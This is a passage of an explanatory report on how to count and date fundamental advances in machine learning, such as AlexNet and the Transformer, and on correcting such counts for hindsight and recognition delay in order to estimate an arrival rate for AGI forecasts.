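# Measuring and Forecasting the Rate of Fundamental Advances in Machine Learning

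## Advances in machine learning and why forecasters count them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all of today's leading systems use one form of it, deep learning. A deep-learning system is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, the network makes a prediction about an example, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks, illustrates this with image recognition, where the first layers learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into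 more complex patterns such as faces.

Progress in machine learning comes from more computing power, more data and better methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have increased the computing power used in their largest training runs about fivefold a year and the size of their datasets about 2.5-fold a year. Better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly two to six each year. Improvement that comes from better methods is usually called algorithmic progress.

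The effect of a better method is easiest to distinguish from the effect of more computing power when a model improves despite using less of it. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than the earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. Extra training compute cannot explain that improvement. More often, a new method and a bigger computer are introduced together, and measuring the method's contribution requires estimating what the same computer would have achieved without it.

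### Six well-known advances

A short list of the big advances from 2005 to 2024 would probably include most of these six:

- Layer-by-layer pretraining (2006): Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained a deep network one layer at a time and only then fine-tuned the whole, which made networks with many layers practical to train.
- AlexNet (2012): a deep network for recognising objects in photographs won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.
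- Residual networks (2015): shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged let researchers train networks more than a hundred layers deep, where extra layers had previously made results worse.
- The Transformer (2017): a network design with an "attention" mechanism, which weighs the parts of a text against one another to find the relevant ones, replaced designs that read word by word and now underlies most leading models.
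- Denoising diffusion models (2020): a network that has learned to remove random noise from pictures a little at a time can start from pure noise and produce a new picture.
- Reasoning models (2024): reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, taught language models to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

In 2006, the network of Hinton and colleagues misclassified 1.25% of a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits. This was a modest improvement over the 1.4% error rate of a rival technique, the support vector machine, and the 1.5% of the best conventionally trained networks that were not hand-tailored to the task. The result mattered because researchers had until then believed deep networks were too difficult to train, as the follow-up paper *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* explains.

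AlexNet then gave reason to reconsider the belief that deep networks needed layer-by-layer pretraining, since its makers trained it from random weights without any. In the prologue to a reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) wrote that the old pessimism had been a mistake and that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". If they are right, data and computing power did much of what pretraining had seemed necessary for.

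AlexNet's success came from a better method as well as more computing power. On a smaller image test, a network with a simpler formula for the output of each unit reached the same training error six times faster than one with the standard formula, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without the simpler formula. They also expected to improve their results just by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. The effects of method and computing power are hard to separate in this paper, as they commonly are in others.

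For counting purposes, a fundamental advance is a new machine learning method or idea that later work builds on widely and that more computing power alone would not have produced. The Transformer fairly clearly qualifies, but the 2006 method is doubtful. Analysts must state how strictly they apply the definition. A strict list might include two advances from these twenty years, and a broad one about twenty.

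### From a count to a date

Forecasters care about such lists because they can help estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and it may still require some number of fundamental advances. Dividing that number by the average rate of advances gives an expected time until AGI.

The arrival rate, written λ, is the expected number of advances per year. The list of six advances in twenty years gives a λ of 0.3, or about one advance every three years. The strict list gives one per decade, and the wide list gives one per year. Someone who believed AGI was two advances away would therefore expect to wait about seven years using the list of six, twenty years using the strict list, and two years using the wide list. A serious calculation would need to refine these estimates.

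A rate of this sort is a base rate, meaning how often something happened in a set of past cases, used as the starting point for a forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a blog post from November 2025, uses one to assess a prediction by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI", with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. The post gives this about a 6% chance. It argues that getting there so soon would probably take a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trend, and that such breakthroughs seem to come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years", at least in the automation of software engineering. The advances on the strict list came at the same pace.

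The set of past cases is the reference class, and a forecast depends a good deal on which one is chosen. Candidates include machine learning since 2005, AI research since its beginnings in 1956, and the whole of science. A 2021 report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy used an extreme version of the 1956 option. It describes a person who goes into isolation that year and learns, once a year, only how much researcher time and computing power had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. The question is what probability this person should now give to AGI by some future year. Excluding everything known about how the technology works guards against a persuasive story about the next breakthrough, but it also ignores real evidence that one is close or far.

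The result is an AI timeline, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. The date depends heavily on the level chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In everyday talk, people reduce a timeline to a single date or a short range. For example, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away in 2026, as reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

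People who expect a longer wait for AGI have often argued that fundamental advances are still missing. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that AGI depends on deep scientific discoveries which "could easily take many decades". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a forecast from 2023, gives a 60% chance that all the fundamental algorithmic improvements will come in time, and calls that estimate optimistic. Such judgements are hard to check or compare without a count of advances, which people have tried to provide for some years. Around 2019 the forecasting site Metaculus described the prediction of algorithmic progress as "a key, unsolved challenge" and asked its users whether the growth of "conceptual AI insights" would remain linear that year, which is close to asking whether λ was constant.

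### The view that scaling and refinement suffice

The rate of fundamental advances matters little to a forecast of AGI if no more of them are needed. Sarma and colleagues use the term "scaling maximalists" for people who expect current designs, more computing power and AI's own help with research to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. On this view, methods will keep improving, but the improvements are incidental and AGI requires no further fundamental advances. The "paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning is sound but insufficient. Some of them expect targeted innovations to produce AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and others expect a more radical departure that could delay it until the 2050s or later. Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting".

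There is decent evidence that much progress in machine learning methods comes in small steps. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in the initial training of just two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind attribute efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes that accumulate, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the Transformer.

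*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. It attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. The first is the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text in sequence. The second is a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on, known as Chinchilla scaling. Only the first is among the six advances above, which suggests that lists based on fame can omit important advances.

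The 88% figure is a problem for both camps. Two innovations dominate, so it hardly supports the view that progress comes from many small steps. But the gain from each innovation grows with computing power, so a good part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may come from applying two old ideas with more computing power. The estimate also relies on extrapolation and covers only the initial training of language models, so it leaves out the reasoning models of 2024.

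Even forecasts based on scaling depend on new methods more than they may appear to. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of "effective compute", a measure that combines hardware with efficiency, by multiplying 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for greater spending and 3 for better algorithms. This gives growth of about 11 times a year, which would be less than 4 times without the better algorithms. Anyone who extends the trend therefore assumes that methods will keep improving at the same pace. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

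The past trend in machine learning progress already includes the effects of the Transformer and other past advances, so an analyst who projects the trend and then adds a bonus for future advances of ordinary size counts those advances twice. Redwood Research's author allows for this by treating some substantial advances as already included in the trend and applying the base rate only to breakthroughs that would change it.

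Most of the disagreement is about how many advances remain, which a count of past ones cannot settle. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach is insufficient for human-level AGI, but they expect at least some of the missing pieces, such as better memory and the ability to keep learning after training, to come from work that large research communities are already doing. They class these as evolutions of the current approach rather than shifts to a new one, and they consider true shifts "near impossible" to predict. They also think such shifts are likely to come when the current approach reaches its limits. If so, the rate of advances during a period of easy scaling could be a poor guide to the rate afterward. The count therefore matters to the degree that fundamental advances are still needed. Nobody has shown that the number needed is zero, or that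 it is large, so the rate is still worth estimating.

### Estimating the rate

To work out how often machine learning produces a fundamental advance, and how far that rate can support a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, forecasters first need a reproducible list of advances. They then need to correct the list for hindsight, because an idea's importance is much clearer ten years later.

Forecasters next need a measure of importance that does not rest on reputation, and they usually base it on citations. In a citation network, every paper is a point, with an arrow to each earlier work in its reference list. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, for example, has an arrow to the 2006 paper by Hinton and colleagues. The AlexNet paper has arrows to the 1980s work on backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight affects a network's errors. A paper's citation count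 is the number of arrows pointing to it. The pattern of arrows holds further information, such as whether the papers that cite AlexNet also cite the older work behind it.

A citation graph does not record why one paper cites another, so a polite mention in an introduction counts as much as a citation of work the paper depends on. A paper from last year has also had little time to be cited, and methods that companies keep secret are missing from the graph. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, for example, it did not publish a research paper explaining how it had trained the model. For these reasons, the computing power that a new method saves is a useful second measure to check against citations.

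After dating and scoring the advances, an analyst can fit a constant arrival rate. The next steps are to allow for advances that cluster and differ greatly in size, and then for changes in research effort, including the growing share of research that AI systems do themselves. Six events are very few, so it helps to compare them with the longer histories of physics, biology and mathematics. It makes sense to use the rate to forecast a date, and to ask which features of future advances can be forecast at all, only after these steps.

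## Making a list of advances that others could reproduce

Two people who list the fundamental advances of the same twenty years will produce the same list only if they agree beforehand on what qualifies, where one advance ends and another begins, which year each belongs to, and where to look for candidates. If the list has only six advances, adding or removing one changes the estimated arrival rate by about 17%.

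### What qualifies

The easiest inclusion rule to check is wide adoption, which counts a method if the people who build leading systems use it. Barnett followed this rule in cataloguing the 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, taking methods "actually implemented, as opposed to highly cited". Of the six advances listed earlier, only the Transformer is among the 36. Barnett left out the later training that produces reasoning models, and layer-by-layer pretraining has fallen out of use. Both models contain residual connections, but these came in as part of the Transformer and have no entry of their own. An adoption rule can therefore omit an idea once everyone takes it for granted. It also includes a lot of engineering, such as methods for splitting one model across thousands of chips.

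A rule based on performance is closer to the usual meaning of an advance. The Median Group, which built an early forecasting model from counts of insights, defined insights as advances in understanding that allow "improvements in capacity without increase in resources expended" (quoted in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*). But the size of a gain depends on how it is measured. Earlier researchers had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested key innovations from those years in small training runs and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. A method could therefore fail a performance threshold in a small experiment and pass it in a large one, so the rule has to specify the amount of computing power and the older method used for comparison.

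Other analysts look for advances that start a new line of research. *Question 5*, a forum post about AGI timelines, counts only discoveries that shift the field's basic paradigms, and suggests deep learning, Transformers and Q-learning (a 1989 method for learning from rewards) as examples. This criterion suits the word "fundamental", but would select different papers from a rule based on influence. *Knowledge Combination Analysis* (Wang, Maynard and colleagues, 2024) examined which earlier works are cited together in nearly 300,000 AI publications. It found that radically new ideas were relatively rare, and that papers combining existing knowledge in highly conventional ways had the most scientific impact.

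Experts can vote on which advances to list without defining what counts as an advance, but their criteria then remain unstated. Others can repeat the vote only if the organisers publish the question, the candidates and the individual votes.

### One advance or several

The list can count the Transformer as one advance or several. ICLR (2025), a leading machine learning conference, gave an award to the 2014 paper that introduced a form of attention for translation, and described it as a foundation for Transformers. The Transformer also uses residual connections and layer normalisation, a 2016 technique that keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The 2017 Transformer paper mainly added a design that relies on attention instead of reading word by word. Residual networks are already on the list of six, so counting attention, layer normalisation and the 2017 design separately turns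 one entry into three, which raises the total to eight and the rate from 0.3 to 0.4 a year.

Residual connections pose the same problem. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) gives the basic formula, in which a block of layers adds its result to its own input:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \operatorname{Block}(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the input to block $l$. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) finds a similar function in the LSTM, whose gate lets past information flow into the present state. Highway Networks, from earlier in 2015, extended the idea to ordinary layered networks, using gates that learn how much to carry forward. An analyst could reasonably treat the 2015 residual network as a simplification of an older advance.

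Splitting advances into parts doesn't distort a forecast as long as the number still needed is counted in the same unit. Suppose the six advances break into twenty parts, or about 3.3 parts each. Someone who thought AGI was two advances away should now think it is 6.7 parts away, and at one part a year the expected wait is still about seven years. Dividing two Transformer-sized advances by the rate for Transformer parts would wrongly give two years. The easiest convention for two people to apply in the same way is probably to count the smallest piece that other researchers have adopted separately.

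### Which year to record

The possible dates for a single advance can be decades apart, as they are for backpropagation. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the underlying mathematics appeared in work of the early 1960s, and Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient procedure in a 1970 master's thesis that did not refer to neural networks. Paul Werbos described an application to neural networks in 1981. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed by experiment that the procedure produces useful internal representations, and it became popular. In a 2018 interview cited in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton agreed that many people had invented it independently before 1986.

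The idea of backpropagation dates from about 1960, the first publication of the efficient version from 1970, and the first convincing demonstration from 1986. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) gives the date as "1970 ± a Decade or so". The online *Timeline of machine learning* has entries for backpropagation or its development at 1970, 1974, 1981, 1985–1986 and 1986, so a program that counted rows would record five advances.

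The choice of date can affect the long-run rate because some ideas take much longer than others to prove themselves. If the delay were constant, the choice would shift every date equally and not change the long-run rate. Researchers proposed diffusion models in 2015, only five years before the version on the list. The choice of date also determines whether advances near the start or end of the period count. OpenAI never published the training method behind its 2024 reasoning model, but DeepSeek published a detailed method for its own in January 2025. Under a strict publication rule, reasoning models fall outside 2005 to 2024, leaving five advances and a rate of 0.25 per year.

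For forecasting, the date of the first convincing demonstration is usually the best choice, because that is roughly when a method begins to improve real systems. The date of the first idea also tends to get earlier as historians find forerunners. Whoever compiles the list still needs a test for "convincing", such as matching the best rival method on a recognised task. Recording all three dates takes little effort and lets others redo the count.

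### Where to find candidates

Prizes identify important people more reliably than they identify methods that can be dated. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) credits John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton with "foundational discoveries and inventions" that enable machine learning with neural networks, a description of two careers that includes no year to put on a list.

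Conference test-of-time awards name individual papers. For work presented in 2016, ICLR (2026) chose two papers, including one on an influential image generator. The IEEE Computer Society (2026) honoured two from a computer vision conference, including one on residual networks. ICML (2026) chose one on a method for learning from rewards. ACL (2026), a language-processing association, chose three from different meetings in its field, including one that introduced a dataset. That makes eight winners for one year. Each award except ACL's covers a single conference. The awards also look back ten years, as does the NeurIPS award, so the Transformer paper, presented at NeurIPS in 2017, is not yet eligible there. A more serious problem is that a committee that picks one or two papers every year will produce a steady rate regardless of what happens in the field. The awards are therefore useful for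 finding candidates but cannot show whether advances are speeding up or slowing down.

Citation rankings allow the number of advances to vary, but papers can rank highly for any kind of usefulness. The South China Morning Post reported that the residual network paper came first in a *Nature* ranking of the century's 25 most-cited papers, with between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database. The University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars* puts the Transformer seventh and AlexNet eighth. The list also includes a review article on deep learning and guidelines for reporting medical and other research reviews. Hinton appears only for AlexNet and the review article, so the 2006 pretraining paper did not make the list.

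Curated databases combine several rules. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models and marks a model as notable if it meets any one of several criteria, according to its *Inclusion* page. These include more than 5,000 citations, the best performance on a recognised test, a high training cost, more than a million monthly users, historical significance, and the judgement of Epoch's staff. The resulting list is very wide. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* put the number of notable models at more than 800. The database also leaves out ideas on their own, because every entry must be a model that someone trained. For example, it includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early learning machine, but excludes a historically significant theoretical work on the same kind of system.

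Textbook histories offer more considered judgements, but they are slow to include recent work and tend to favour advances that fit a neat sequence, each building on the last. Online chronologies can have much looser criteria for inclusion. The *Timeline of machine learning*, for example, starts in 1642 with Blaise Pascal's calculating machine. Expert surveys can cover last year's work and some methods that companies have not published, though respondents know their own specialities best. A sensible approach is to pool candidates from several sources and then apply one written rule to all of them.

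### Three lists for 2005 to 2024

The table applies three rules to the same twenty years. Under the strict rule, a method counts as an advance if it changed the standard approach in several areas of machine learning. Under the middle rule, a method counts if it started a line of research that many groups followed. Under the wide rule, a method or finding counts if researchers other than its inventors came to use it routinely.

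| Year | Advance | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Layer-by-layer pretraining | Middle, wide |
| 2010 | Rectified linear units, the simpler unit formula AlexNet later used | Wide |
| 2012 | AlexNet | All three |
| 2013 | Word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers | Wide |
| 2013 | Variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and generate data | Wide |
| 2013 | Deep Q-networks, which learned video games from the screen | Wide |
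| 2014 | Generative adversarial networks, in which one network tries to fool another | Wide |
| 2014 | Attention for translation | Wide |
| 2014 | Adam, a method for adjusting weights during training | Wide |
| 2015 | Batch normalisation, which stabilises training | Wide |
| 2015 | Residual networks | Middle, wide |
| 2016 | AlphaGo's combination of neural networks and game-tree search | Wide |
| 2017 | Sparse mixture of experts, which uses only part of a large network at a time | Wide |
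| 2017 | The Transformer | All three |
| 2017 | Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences | Wide |
| 2018 | Pretraining Transformers on general text, then adapting them to a task | Wide |
| 2020 | Learning a task from examples in the prompt, shown by GPT-3 | Wide |
| 2020 | Denoising diffusion models | Middle, wide |
| 2022 | Chinchilla scaling | Wide |
| 2024 | Reasoning models | Middle, wide |

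The lists of two, six and twenty advances give the rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 a year used earlier. These lists are illustrations, not findings. Residual connections are now standard in both image networks and Transformers, so there is a good case for adding them to the strict list, which would raise its rate by half. Generative adversarial networks arguably belong on the middle list as much as layer-by-layer pretraining does. Even so, none of the changes to units or dates described above affects the rate nearly as much as switching from the strict rule to the wide one, which raises it tenfold.

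### Checking that raters agree

To test whether a rule is reproducible, an analyst can give several people the same written rule and the same pool of candidates, and have each person accept or reject every candidate without seeing the others' answers. The pool should include plenty of plausible failures. Simple percentage agreement is misleading here because most candidates are easy to reject. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

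$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In this formula, $p_o$ is the share of candidates on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters each accept 20 of 100 candidates, and 12 of their choices are the same. They also both reject 72, so $p_o$ is 0.84. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.68, so kappa is 0.5. That is only moderate agreement, although 84% sounds high. Comparing only the totals would hide the disagreement, because both raters would report 20 advances, or one a year, even though each chose eight that the other rejected.

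It is better to record the votes before any discussion and report the range of rates across raters. High agreement would show that others can reproduce the list, but not that the list is right. Raters may agree on AlexNet, for example, more because they know it is famous than because it fits the rule.

### When the threshold falls over time

A reply to *Question 5* shows how counting discoveries can make a slowing field appear to be accelerating. In its example, the gaps between discoveries shrink from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, while each discovery adds half as much knowledge as the one before. The last column below gives the knowledge gained divided by the time it took.

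| Discovery | Time | Gap | Knowledge added | Knowledge per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 0.19 |

If a breakthrough must add at least 1/16, the first five discoveries qualify and arrive faster and faster, but the sixth is too small and the count stops. An analyst who then lowers the threshold to 1/32 can keep the count accelerating, even though knowledge is now growing at less than a fifth of its original pace.

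The post's author replied that it becomes "increasingly sketchy" to describe such small steps as breakthroughs. That is a fair objection to lowering the threshold, but the commenter pointed out that even a fixed threshold gives no warning before the count stops. The commenter also thought the same problem would arise more gradually if each discovery were 99% as large as the last, which is partly right. In that case, progress would speed up until about the hundredth discovery. It would then slow to less than half its peak before discoveries fell below 1/16, while the count continued to accelerate.

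This can happen without anyone deliberately lowering a threshold. Raters remember recent work more easily, so a small advance from last year can seem as large as a big one from 2012, though recent advances can also be underrated because their importance isn't recognized until later. Searching some periods more thoroughly than others has a similar effect. In June 2026, Epoch AI's database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after it, and Epoch describes the earlier coverage as quite sparse. Thresholds can also rise. The *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier set of rules, required only 1,000 citations, while Epoch now requires 5,000.

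One way to keep the standard for inclusion constant is to compare each candidate with a named advance. The insight-based model that Epoch AI reviewed used a count of discoveries since 1945 that its makers judged at least as significant as the LSTM. That standard is harder to relax by accident than a word like "major". Raters can also compare pairs of advances from different decades and record a rough size for each, so that a decline in size is visible before advances become too small to list. An analyst who changes the rule partway through needs to apply the new version to every earlier candidate.

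## Correcting the list for hindsight

In 2026, anyone who lists past advances knows what happened after each one, and a written inclusion rule doesn't remove that knowledge. This knowledge causes four separate errors. Some add entries and others remove them, and they affect old and recent years differently, so together they can create a trend where none exists.

| Error | Effect on older years | Effect on recent years |
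|---|---|---|
| Raters know which ideas succeeded | Count probably too high | Small |
| The field takes time to recognise an advance | Small | Count too low |
| People forget ideas that they once hailed and that later failed | Small, since the failures have dropped out | Count too high, since some current favourites will fail |
| Early work earns credit only after a later success | Count too high, dates too early | Count too low |

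### Knowing how things turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, in a paper later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups was told a different outcome, so three of the four received false information.

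Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who had also read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events, two of which he tested on two sets of students. In all 24, students who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. In one version, students rated how relevant it was that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". Those told of a British victory rated it 5.78 out of 7, and those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11.

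Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Another 80 students were asked to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. When 94 others guessed how students without the report had answered, the gain was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The database also lists a failure from 2024, but the sentence it quotes from that study nearly matches one in Seda and colleagues' abstract, so the two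 may describe the same participants. The bias probably exists, but the 1975 figures are not a reliable estimate of its size.

Hindsight bias probably adds doubtful successes to the older years of a list of advances. Layer-by-layer pretraining had modest test results, and it looks like a breakthrough largely because of what deep learning did later. Advances also look more separate and sudden than they were, because people forget rival approaches and partial results. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained of historians "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". The bias could also remove an entry if an advance seems so obvious in retrospect that a rater assumes more computing power would have produced it anyway. Fischhoff's students estimated probabilities and did not compile lists, so the net effect on a count is a matter of judgement.

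### How long recognition takes

Recognition delay is the time between an advance's publication and its general acceptance as important. It makes the recent part of any list too short. In extreme cases a paper attracts few citations for years or decades and then suddenly attracts many, and researchers call such papers sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers, using a score they named the beauty coefficient. To calculate it, they drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year, $t_m$, and added up how far the paper fell below the line in each year:

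$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in year $t$ and $c_t$ is the number of citations the paper received that year. A paper with no citations until year 10, when it receives ten, scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45, enough for the top 1% of papers. A paper whose yearly citations rise by one each year, from zero to ten, scores zero.

Ke and colleagues found that scores ran continuously from low to extreme, with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. In one extreme case, citations took off only in 2002 for Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many variables with a few. Among the thousand highest-scoring papers, about 80% drew at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Long delays seem to be common when the people who need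 an idea work in a different field from the people who had it.

A forecaster needs to know what share of important papers the field neglected at first. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) reports instead that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. This low figure doesn't show that important papers rarely start slowly, because most neglected papers never become important.

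The delay between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has grown. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) reports that before 1940, 61% of physics prizes came within ten years of the discovery and 11% came after more than twenty. After 1985, the shares were 15% and 60%. Delays also grew in chemistry and medicine. The 2026 prizes fit the pattern, coming two to four decades after the discoveries, according to *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* (Shoba, 2026). The medicine prize, for example, rewarded work on light-sensitive proteins whose key papers appeared in 2002 and 2003.

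The longer wait for Nobel Prizes is compatible with either a falling or a rising rate of breakthroughs. Becattini and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that fundamental science now produces fewer breakthroughs, so committees reach further into the past. But a single prize can cover at most two discoveries, so a rise in the number of breakthroughs could also lengthen the wait by creating a queue. Becattini and colleagues reply that a higher rate should also have produced more discoveries on the scale of relativity, which doesn't seem to have happened. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, lists both the queue and sleeping beauties (discoveries whose importance is recognized late) as possible reasons.

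The wait for a Nobel Prize also depends too much on the committee's backlog to serve as a correction for machine learning. The inventors of CRISPR gene editing waited only eight years. The delay also varies with the type of discovery. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) found that the committee took more than twice as long to reward phenomena that scientists had observed before understanding them as it did to reward those predicted by theory. If something similar holds for machine learning, where researchers often find that a method works before anyone can explain why, using one average delay will correct some advances too much and others too little.

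### Awards at the time and ten years later

Conference prizes provide a more direct check for machine learning. Four of the six advances on the middle list appeared at large conferences that give a best-paper award in the year of publication and a test-of-time award about ten years later.

| Advance | Conference | Best-paper award | Test-of-time award |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | NIPS 2012 | No | 2022 |
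| Residual networks | CVPR 2016 | Yes | 2026 |
| The Transformer | NIPS 2017 | No | Not yet eligible |
| Denoising diffusion models | NeurIPS 2020 | No | Not yet eligible |

NeurIPS, then called NIPS, gave three best-paper awards in 2017, and none went to the Transformer paper. One went to a method for playing games with hidden information, such as poker (TWIML AI, *NeurIPS Best Paper*, 2018). In the published reviews of the Transformer paper, the first reviewer called it "a quite strikingly different approach" and noted its record results in translation (NeurIPS, 2017). But the reviewer judged it as a method for turning one sequence into another, which is a much narrower claim than people make for it now.

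Other test-of-time winners also went without a best-paper award when they were new. NeurIPS (2025) honoured Faster R-CNN, a 2015 method for finding objects in images, which had more than 56,700 citations by then. ICML chose a 2016 paper on training many copies of a game-playing agent at once. But committees sometimes recognise an important paper immediately. The paper that introduced GPT-3 was one of the three best-paper winners listed in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #NeurIPS2020 award winners* (2020).

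One of the four advances won a best-paper award, which is far better than chance, since each conference accepted hundreds of papers. But the awards still missed the other three, which limits their use for counting advances as they happen. Best-paper committees reward rigour and originality more than likely influence, so a paper that won no prize may still have been noticed. AlexNet, for example, had won a famous contest before its paper appeared. The match between the list and the test-of-time awards is partly circular, because later honours helped put these papers on the list. A larger comparison would be worth doing, and could start from Huang's *Best Paper Awards in Computer Science*, which lists the winners at 32 conferences since 1996. The ten-year awards would have to be added.

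### Forgotten failures and late credit

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues presented capsule networks at the same 2017 conference as the Transformer. Capsule networks were designed to help image systems track how an object's parts fit together, and they attracted much excitement as a possible replacement for the standard design. Few systems use them today, and they appear on none of the three illustrative lists.

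Leaving out ideas that later faded is correct if the aim is to count real advances, but it skews comparisons with recent years, whose ideas have had less time to fade. Someone who counted breakthroughs in 2017 might well have included capsule networks, and someone who counts them in 2026 will include a few ideas that later fade too. This makes the recent rate look higher than the old one. An analyst can correct for this by recording failures as well as successes. If half of the ideas that experts hailed in past years kept their standing, a newly hailed idea should count as half an advance.

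Late credit distorts the list in the opposite direction, making progress appear to slow down. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of friendships in a small social group, and few people cited it for about thirty years. According to Ke and colleagues, the study became important in network science after a later paper used its data as a test case. In machine learning, the 2015 proposal for diffusion models became much more famous after the 2020 version worked well. Historians can find such forerunners of old successes, but they can't yet identify the neglected papers of 2024 that later work will make famous. Dating each advance by its first convincing demonstration avoids most of this distortion.

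### Dividing by the share recognised so far

Insurers face a similar problem at the end of every year, when some customers have had accidents but have not yet claimed. Actuaries use earlier years to work out what share of claims usually arrives by a given date, and divide the number received so far by that share. For advances, the formula is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n}{F(a)}$$

where $n$ is the number of advances of a given age that the field has already recognised, $F(a)$ is the share it eventually recognises that it will have recognised by age $a$, and $\hat{N}$ is the estimated final number.

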